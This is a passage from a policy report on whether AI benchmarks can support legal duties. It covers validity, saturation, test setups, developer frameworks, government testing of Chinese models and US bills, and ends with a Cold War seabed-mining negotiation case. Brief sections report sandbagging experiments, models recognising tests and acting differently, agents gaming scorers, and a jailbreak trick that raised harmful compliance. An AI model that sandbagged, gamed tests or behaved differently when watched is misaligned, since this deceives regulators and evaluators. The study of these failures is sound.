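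Mistakes by developers and regulators also affect different people. A developer that misreads a score may waste some training time, but when a regulator misreads one, most of the people harmed had no part in the test. Koyejo adds that a company can try a product on its own staff before relying on it, while a regulator often needs its evidence before anyone uses the model.

A benchmark score that triggers a legal duty also has to measure the capability the duty is meant to cover. In the policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with PhDs get about 65 percent right. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three subjects. It is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science generally, and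 it gives little support to some developers' claim that a model has graduate-level reasoning. A duty triggered by "expert-level reasoning" would depend on this last inference, the weakest of the three.

### What reviewers found

Most benchmarks come with little evidence that they could be used to certify a model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) screened 46,114 papers from leading conferences and had 29 specialists review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. About 78 percent of these papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested concept, such as harmlessness. Only 53 percent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

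The choice of questions can also distort the result. At least 27 percent of the benchmarks used questions partly because they were easy to obtain. If researchers borrow problems from an exam that bans calculators, for example, the numbers will be easy to work with by hand, and a high score won't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This would matter a great deal near a threshold. If the questions are a random sample of all those the makers might have asked, the usual margin of error is:

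Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model gets 70 percent of 448 questions right, the margin of error is about 4.2 points in either direction. Its developer could credibly argue that the model belonged on the other side of a threshold set at 68 or 72 percent.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only research published up to 2024, so it leaves out the confidential tests that companies and governments use for the most dangerous capabilities.

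A model can even pass a benchmark without doing the intended task. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the drain that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent once researchers removed the images with drains. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but wrote in a personal capacity, reviewed about 100 studies of this kind from 2014 to 2024. They also report that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

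The review specifically covers criticism, found by starting with well-known critiques and following the references, so it is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does. It reaches the fairly moderate conclusion that benchmarks can't provide the assurance lawmakers want, either on their own or as the main evidence.

### From a pass rate to a risk

A further problem with safety benchmarks is that they mostly count bad answers, while regulators care about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 percent test only for risks that researchers already know well, typically with fixed prompts. It also found that 79 percent rely mainly on a pass or fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity.

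To turn a failure rate into a risk, a regulator would at least need to know how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues take the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse in a benchmark. They multiply that share by how often such requests appear in a large collection of real conversations.

| Type of request | Not refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
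|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The paper's printed results for violence and sexual content don't match the products of its inputs, so the table gives corrected figures. The model had its highest failure rate on violence, but users would encounter far more failures on sexual content. The last column still doesn't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds about sexual content.

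### The questions nobody asked

The benchmarks that companies most often report measure almost nothing about the most serious risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act.

They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication and self-improvement, or automating AI research, the capabilities that matter most for loss of human control over an AI system. Only 5 questions tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 tested hacking. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category.

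The language model's classifications agreed well with experts' on a sample of 597 questions, but some of them look odd. It classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, as probing a tendency to use abilities harmfully. If anything, this makes the zero counts easier to believe, because a model that labels so many academic questions this way would probably not have missed every question about self-replication.

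Later writers have overstated this finding. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites it as showing zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues studied only six benchmarks. Nearly 60 percent of the questions came from one of them, MMLU, a test of academic subjects that was not designed to detect self-replication. The study left out coding tests and specialised evaluations of dangerous capabilities, some of which are confidential. Citing the usual public scores therefore doesn't show that a company has assessed these risks, though it may have other tests that cover them better.

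Those other tests often use agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Agent tests come closer to the risks that worry regulators, but they are harder to build. Caban describes a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks about airline bookings, which can happen if the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged.

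### One model, two scores

The test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, time and software around a model, can matter as much as the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to figure out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, shows that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and up to 62.7 percent with the standard setup. No law uses this benchmark, but if one imposed duties at 80 percent, the choice of setup would decide whether they applied to GPT-6 Astra.

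OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The standard software discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

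Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard setup and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the adapted one.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a standard setup and an adapted one. The standard setup lets people compare models from different companies through the same simple interface. The adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A rule about dangerous capabilities should probably use something like the adapted setup, since a criminal would use features such as memory. But someone may later find a better setup, and a model that the regulator had measured below the threshold could then score above it without having changed.

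Changing the test setup can change how models rank as well as their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI used its two settings to claim a win over an Anthropic model. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The dispute then turned to whether the official software lacked features that Anthropic's models already had.

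### How quickly a test wears out

Scores on a new benchmark can rise very fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported official ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, scored 62.7 percent with the same standard setup. A legal threshold of 50 percent would have been far above the first two scores and well below the third. With an adapted setup, the test has almost no room left to show further improvement.

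A benchmark becomes saturated when leading models answer nearly everything correctly, so that their scores no longer tell them apart. Koyejo cites research finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks have reached this point. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the process with a simple model of how much a single question reveals:

Information = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

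The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches the ability of the best current models. It falls as the two move apart, because a question that every model or no model can answer provides almost no information. Exposure runs from 0 for a question that developers and models have never seen to 1 for one they can fully predict.

Suppose every leading model correctly answers the 900 easy questions on a 1,000-question benchmark. If one model also solves 40 of the 100 hard questions and another solves 60, they score 94 and 96 percent. The scores look nearly tied, although the second model solved 50 percent more of the hard questions. The benchmark's makers can add harder questions, but Esposito and Zhang argue that these cost more and more to write because fewer and fewer people know enough to write them.

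A saturated benchmark, one that every model passes, is less useful for showing that a model is safe than for warning that it may be dangerous. While models were failing basic virology tests, a company could reasonably argue that its model would be little help to someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus. The company loses that argument once every model passes, but a regulator still can't treat the scores as proof of danger, because making a virus takes much more than answering questions about one.

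### Learning the test and recognising it

Scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the text that a model learns from, the model can memorise them, a problem known as contamination. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to a programming website before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. In another study they cite, developers had reported how much training and test data overlapped for only 9 of 30 models.

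Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test without copying any of its questions. Such practice may teach a real skill, so it isn't necessarily cheating. But it tends to raise the score more than it raises general ability, and some developers do more of it than others, so rankings partly reflect how much each developer trained for the test. AI agents can also exploit the scoring to earn points without completing the task, according to research that Koyejo cites.

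A legal duty could give a developer an incentive to make a model look less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on questions about dangerous capabilities. The models did so while maintaining their performance on harmless questions. A developer could use the same method to keep a model below a legal threshold.

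A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Test scenarios are often tidier than real requests, and may involve an invented company or a temptation that seems too convenient. If training has rewarded a model for behaving carefully in such situations, it may be more careful there than with ordinary users. The tests would then fail to measure how it behaves in ordinary use, which is what the testers need to know.

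Volkswagen also installed software in its diesel cars that used signals such as steering wheel position to detect an emissions test, and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

The comparison with Volkswagen works well for a developer who secretly trains a model to fail tests. It works less well for a model that picked up this behavior during training, because nobody may have intended it and investigators may find no line of code that causes it. Unlike AI regulators, Volkswagen's regulators also knew exactly what they wanted to measure, and researchers could check it by attaching instruments to a car and driving it on ordinary roads. A model might help with a weapon in only one conversation in ten million, or only after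 a user tries something no tester has thought of, so tests could miss it.

### Can a test support predictions about unseen cases?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that even AI benchmarks with better questions could not reliably predict how a model will respond to untested requests. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds, because they understand how speed and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine a language model's answer. A model that refuses a thousand harmful requests may therefore comply with the next, and a regulator can't say how likely that is. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will certify some unsafe models.

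They tested the argument on 11 language models, using 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark. They presented each request in 20 ways that changed the formatting or the surrounding instructions but not the meaning, which gave 35,200 responses. Sometimes changing lower case to upper case turned a refusal into help. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percent depending on the wording, and for one it varied by as much as 20 percent.

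The models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best ones. The experiment also partly undercuts its own conclusion, because Stanovsky and colleagues found the weakness by running a larger benchmark, which a regulator could do too. A larger benchmark would catch sensitivity to wording, but not failures that nobody has thought to test for.

Their argument is much stronger against the claim that a model is safe, which covers every request anyone might make, than against the claim that it can do something dangerous. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, it has that ability, and we can conclude this without a theory of its inner workings. The main doubt would be whether it had memorised the solution. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to imposing a legal duty than to lifting one.

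Defenders of benchmarks can also reply that regulators are never certain, and that a test only has to be better evidence than the alternatives. Without benchmarks, regulators would have to rely on training compute, developers' assurances or reports of past harm. Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses instead of models. People would have to supervise AI in high-risk work such as medical diagnosis, while low-risk products such as summarising tools would carry warnings. This seems sensible for a hospital, but a model that could help someone build a weapon has no single use to classify, and that person won't follow the rules on supervision.

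The reply is persuasive as long as the benchmark remains better than a compute threshold after it becomes law. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 6 of them, along with 30 harmless models. A benchmark does better, covering 8 of the dangerous models and only 15 harmless ones. But if the benchmark starts to trigger expensive duties and some developers train their models to do badly on it, it might cover only 4 of the dangerous models, fewer than the compute threshold, which is harder to cheat. Real numbers would be hard to get, because almost all the evidence about benchmarks comes from tests that had no legal consequences.

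## Who contests and reshapes AI measurements, and by what means?

Companies use benchmark scores to sell models, and politicians use them to argue about regulation, so the scores matter even when they have no legal consequences. Companies influence the results by choosing which scores to publish and deciding what would count as dangerous. Governments test models from rival countries. People who had no part in designing the tests want a say in them.

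### Choosing which scores to publish

Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and, by luck, each beats the other on ten. If each developer announces only the ten tests its model won, both can make their own model look better without reporting anything false.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these, 146 (63 percent) were each highlighted by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even the most frequently highlighted, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

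Developers also choose what to say a test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a coding test, but only 54 percent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who sees a high reasoning score may not realise that the model was writing code.

Some companies also help make the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a related case in which OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch AI. Neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a high score on the test. They had only a verbal agreement that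 OpenAI would not train on the problems. These facts don't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but they gave outsiders a good reason to want stronger assurance.

Criticism of a test may not make developers stop using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of the exam's mentions in 2025 came after that estimate. This evidence is limited, because the exam was new that year and its use would probably have grown anyway.

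None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in press releases and company blogs tested safety. But developers usually report safety tests in longer technical documents, which the study did not cover.

### A company revises its own threshold

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which define the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The developer usually sets these thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed them. Anthropic's threshold for autonomous work has changed a lot since 2023.

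The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model completed half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024, the company replaced this numerical trigger with a descriptive one, which a model would meet if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Simpler autonomous tasks became a checkpoint that called only for more testing.

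Anthropic said a year of using the policy had taught it to be more flexible. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades such policies, lowered Anthropic's grade, objecting that the company had replaced precise thresholds with qualitative ones. Both had a point, because whether an AI can replace a researcher is closer to what people worry about than whether it can pass half of a task list, but outsiders can check the task list much more easily.

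In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels with different safeguards. The higher level would be reached if AI progress sped up enough to fit two years of normal growth into one. Anthropic measured growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and estimated that it rose about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth in one would therefore be an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

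The lower level became hard to test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the work well, but they were judging their employer's product, a conflict of interest much like the World Bank's.

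In the third version of the policy, released the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It explained that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that pausing would not help if competitors continued. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

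Anthropic's reasons are plausible, since nobody knew in 2023 how to write such a policy well. But the company was free to weaken its promise just as it became difficult to rule out that the threshold had been reached. Because Anthropic publishes each version, critics can at least see what changed.

### Testing a rival's models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" showed that "American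 AI dominates."

A later evaluation gives more detail about how such a comparison works. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software, non-public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software, public (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
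| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated overall ability | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

The last row comes from a method that education researchers use to compare students who have taken different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

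An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI found that the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

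CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so the company had reported at least that score accurately. Most of the disagreement was about which tests to use. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used private tasks, which made it hard for any developer to train on the answers.

But CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and that choice helped determine the gap. By plain averages of the published scores, DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by about 8 percentage points. Without hacking and abstract reasoning, the gap was about 2 points. Hacking belongs in a test of national security risk, but a school that wants a mathematics tutor could reasonably ignore it.

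Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have responded publicly to CAISI's evaluation, though some criticism came from the press. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It noted that CAISI found a widening gap between the United States and China, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one.

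Results from Britain give some support to CAISI's estimates. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap, comparing a Chinese model released in June 2026 with an American one from December 2025. The British and American governments also tested a Chinese model together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They are allies, so their agreement is better evidence that the tests were technically sound than that the tests were politically neutral.

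CAISI's GLM-5.2 report seems fairly balanced. CAISI called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and used a mathematics prompt from the model's developer that raised the model's scores by 5 to 10 percent. It also found that the model never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building software attacks. But for the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. This makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but the gap between the products people can use may differ from the one CAISI measured.

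CAISI's measure of political bias is much easier to contest. It records how often a model agrees with talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The results may be accurate, but American officials decided which country's propaganda to look for. CAISI (2025) also used a larger set of questions in its December 2025 evaluation and warned that the scores could not be compared directly with those from September.

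A good score may not satisfy a government that distrusts the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This concern is reasonable, since a model might recognise that it is being tested, but it means a Chinese company could pass every available test and still be under suspicion.

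China has responded more directly to accusations of misconduct. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that Washington was politicising an ordinary technical practice, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). China also has its own AI safety tests, and CAICT, a government research institute, has invited Chinese companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

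### People with no say in the test

Branford and Kraft argue that even skilled researchers often have little power over benchmarks. Anyone can publish one, but well-funded companies have much more influence over which ones become widely used. A researcher's work may go unnoticed if it ignores the popular benchmarks. The philosopher Iris Marion Young called a related condition powerlessness, which Branford and Kraft describe as "participation without authority over its terms."

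They use languages other than English as an example. Developers have little reason to pay for better training data in a language that no popular benchmark covers, and the best-known multilingual tests are often translations of English ones. Data from Baack and colleagues fit this argument. The only multilingual benchmark among the 15 most popular in their data is a translation of the English-language MMLU. They also found that 44 percent of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39 percent in universities, but only 0.4 percent in government.

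Branford and Kraft describe these as structural harms, which can arise even when everyone involved means well. They show convincingly that influence is concentrated, but they have less evidence that different benchmarks would shift much money or attention to neglected languages. Developers also follow their paying customers, which may limit that shift.

*The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026), an essay for India's Observer Research Foundation, makes a similar argument about countries. Western fairness tests mostly miss the caste and religious stereotypes that Indian researchers have found in language models. Deshmukh therefore calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that each country's institutions should be able to design and check tests that reflect its own languages, laws and risks.

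The caste example is persuasive because a model can score well on an imported test that misses a harm that matters a lot in India. But if every country writes its own test, scores become harder to compare, and a government could choose questions that favour its own companies. Farm negotiators did something similar when each proposed the formula that suited their own country's subsidies. A shared core of tests with national additions might avoid some of these problems.

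Civil society groups had a formal role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office began the process in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, and independent experts led the drafting. The big developers had separate workshops with those experts. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that other participants could often do little more than vote online for questions they wanted answered.

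They also disagreed about which risks developers should have to assess. The March 2025 draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to those they could consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. The final code, published that July, requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones to pursue.

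The code also lets developers define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, subject to review by the AI Office. A company threshold like Anthropic's can therefore help a company show that it complies with European law. Companies could also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, although the AI Act still applies to Meta.

### Tests that borrow the name of standards

The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, although evaluations remained central to its work. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, think that mixing the terms "evaluation" and "standard" gives evaluations a legitimacy they haven't earned. NIST defines a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional body.

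In other industries, people first agree on a standard and then test whether a product meets it. For crash safety, they would decide how much force a passenger may experience in a crash, and then crash the car. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies often reverse this order by publishing a test of fairness or child safety, which then takes the place of an agreement on what fairness or safety requires. Making the test also gives the company a reputation for expertise in the subject.

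Abdu and Jacobs's example of how this affects regulation is less convincing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AI testing was far less developed than testing for cars and aeroplanes, and asked for public money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read his testimony as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry's technical experts at its centre. It could have that effect, but Amodei was right that the tests were underdeveloped, and strict rules would also require better tests.

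Developers have a good argument for being involved, because regulators who excluded them would probably get worse tests. Developers know how their models were built and can run tests that outsiders can't, such as examining a model during training. CAISI could measure what American models do without some of their safeguards only because it had access to special versions. Agreement among many parties also takes time, and a new benchmark can be nearly useless within a year.

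This reply justifies giving developers a large role in designing and running tests. It is a much weaker argument for letting them decide how much risk the public should accept. An engineer at an AI company may know better than anyone how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but that knowledge isn't enough to determine whether one failure in a million is acceptable.

Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with experts on each kind of harm and the people affected taking part. They admit that large companies sometimes promote complicated standards to keep out smaller competitors, and that since the 1980s groups of firms have written some standards among themselves to avoid slower public procedures.

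### Washington bargains over who measures

American politicians and companies spent late 2026 disagreeing over who should test advanced models and what should happen after a bad result. None of the proposed laws had passed by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The main proposals differ as follows:

| Proposal | Who would test | What could follow | Status in early December 2026 |
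|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who need no licence | The government could block a model if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| FRONTIER Act | A programme under a new federal regulator | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
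| MONITOR Act | A programme under a new federal regulator | An advanced model would need approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| White House accord | Outside auditors hired by the companies | No legal penalty, because the accord is voluntary | Signed in September by six companies |

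The proposals matter most when a test result is unclear, because they determine whether the uncertainty favours the developer or the regulator. Suppose evaluators can't tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model, because the government would probably fail to prove an imminent catastrophe. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval.

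Anthropic's draft would let a developer dispute the evidence in court before losing the right to sell its model. American companies can usually sue over a regulator's refusal too, but under an approval system their model would normally stay off the market during the case. The delay could cost a developer a lot, since a model may be outdated before a judge rules.

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could pass the federal tests and still have to comply with California law.

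The accord is further along than any of the bills. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, which is close to the order Abdu and Jacobs criticise. The companies will also be the auditors' clients, just as securities issuers were the clients of credit rating agencies before 2008.

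Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but a law would still normally need President Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for another 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act's possible limit on capability growth would need the most ambitious measurement, because a regulator would have to decide how much more capable this year's models were than last year's. CAISI's scale is one candidate. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on it, and GPT-5.5, released within about three months of Opus 4.6, scored 1,260, about a 4.5-fold rise in the odds of solving a task. A limit of 400 points a year would have left room for only about 140 more points. But if the regulator measured only mathematics, it would have seen little growth, because Opus 4.6 already answered more than 90 percent of the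 questions correctly. A company close to the limit would have good reason to argue for a measure with more mathematics in it.

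## What has kept some measures acceptable to opposing sides, and could it work for AI?

American politicians and AI companies have not settled who should test advanced AI models, but governments with much less in common have sometimes used the same measures. During the Cold War and just after it, they negotiated using a shared model of seabed mining and another of acid rain, and they eventually agreed on how to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

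### A model of a mine that nobody had built

In the 1970s several companies hoped to collect manganese nodules, lumps rich in nickel, copper and cobalt, from the deep ocean floor. About 150 countries were negotiating a new law of the sea, under which an international authority would collect payments from the miners. Developing countries expected mining to be very profitable and wanted high payments. Industrial countries expected lower profits and feared that high early payments would stop anyone from investing. Neither side had good figures, because nobody had run such a mine.

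A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by J. D. Nyhart had built a computer model of one, which Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, describes. Given the depth of the water, for example, the model worked out the pumps and pipes a mining ship would need and what they would cost. It then combined each year's costs and revenues into an internal rate of return, the value of r that makes this sum zero:

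Σ (revenueₜ − costsₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

In the standard case, a company would spend about $560 million before it sold any metal. It would then take in $258 million a year, with operating costs of about $100 million, and earn an annual return of 18.14 percent. If revenue were 25 percent lower, the return would fall by about 9 percentage points. Two-thirds of the revenue came from nickel, so delegates who expected different nickel prices could reasonably disagree about whether mining would be profitable.

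### How delegates came to trust it

Developing countries had reason to suspect the model, because a US government agency had paid for it and the American delegation was the first to use it in the talks. In a chapter of Nyhart's *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (1985), Lance Antrim, who helped build the model, explains how delegates came to accept it.

Before publishing the model in March 1978, the MIT team let mining companies, banks and government agencies criticise drafts, and revised it. Later that year Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who led the talks on payments, wanted all delegations to be able to use it. Church groups hosted a Saturday workshop away from UN grounds so that delegates could attend without appearing to endorse the model. Representatives of European mining companies criticised the model there. Their criticism and the team's answers helped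 persuade developing countries that the model was not biased against them.

Jens Evensen, a Norwegian ambassador whom developing countries respected, then asked the team to test his own proposal. He thanked the team for the results and said he would use them to revise the proposal. Delegates could also change the model's assumptions. A delegate who expected nickel to become expensive could enter a high price and see how much a proposed royalty would raise, so the two sides never had to agree on a forecast.

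In 1979 the American delegation used 14 scenarios to show that the draft terms weighed more heavily on barely profitable mines than on very profitable ones. Koh's experts then tested scores of alternatives, many of them on an Apple II computer. They settled on a small royalty plus a share of profits that rose with profitability, and both rates would go up once a company had recovered its investment with interest. These are four of the six cases in the final tests:

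| Case | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total paid to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low profit | 9.8% | 8.6% | $429 million |
| Medium profit | 15.4% | 13.8% | $574 million |
| High profit | 21.7% | 19.5% | $1,015 million |
| Very high profit | 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964 million |

A company would give up 10 to 12 percent of its return in each case, but the authority would receive more than four times as much in the best case shown as in the worst. Developing countries would get large payments if their profit forecasts were right, and mining companies would pay much less if those forecasts were wrong. Each side could therefore accept the deal based on its own forecast.

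### Why the United States still said no

James Sebenius, who used the model as an adviser to the American delegation, compared four negotiations that relied on models. He argues in *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) that a model that seems independent and credible can help negotiators find joint gains and change position without appearing to concede. But he warns that models may be irrelevant where the negotiators' basic values clash.

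The American rejection of the treaty fits that warning. The Reagan administration reviewed the treaty for a year and asked for many changes, but none to the payment terms. It objected to rules that would make companies share technology, to limits on production and to how little control the United States would have over the authority's decisions. Negotiators could use the model to estimate what a royalty would cost a mining company, but not to decide whether an international authority should control the seabed.

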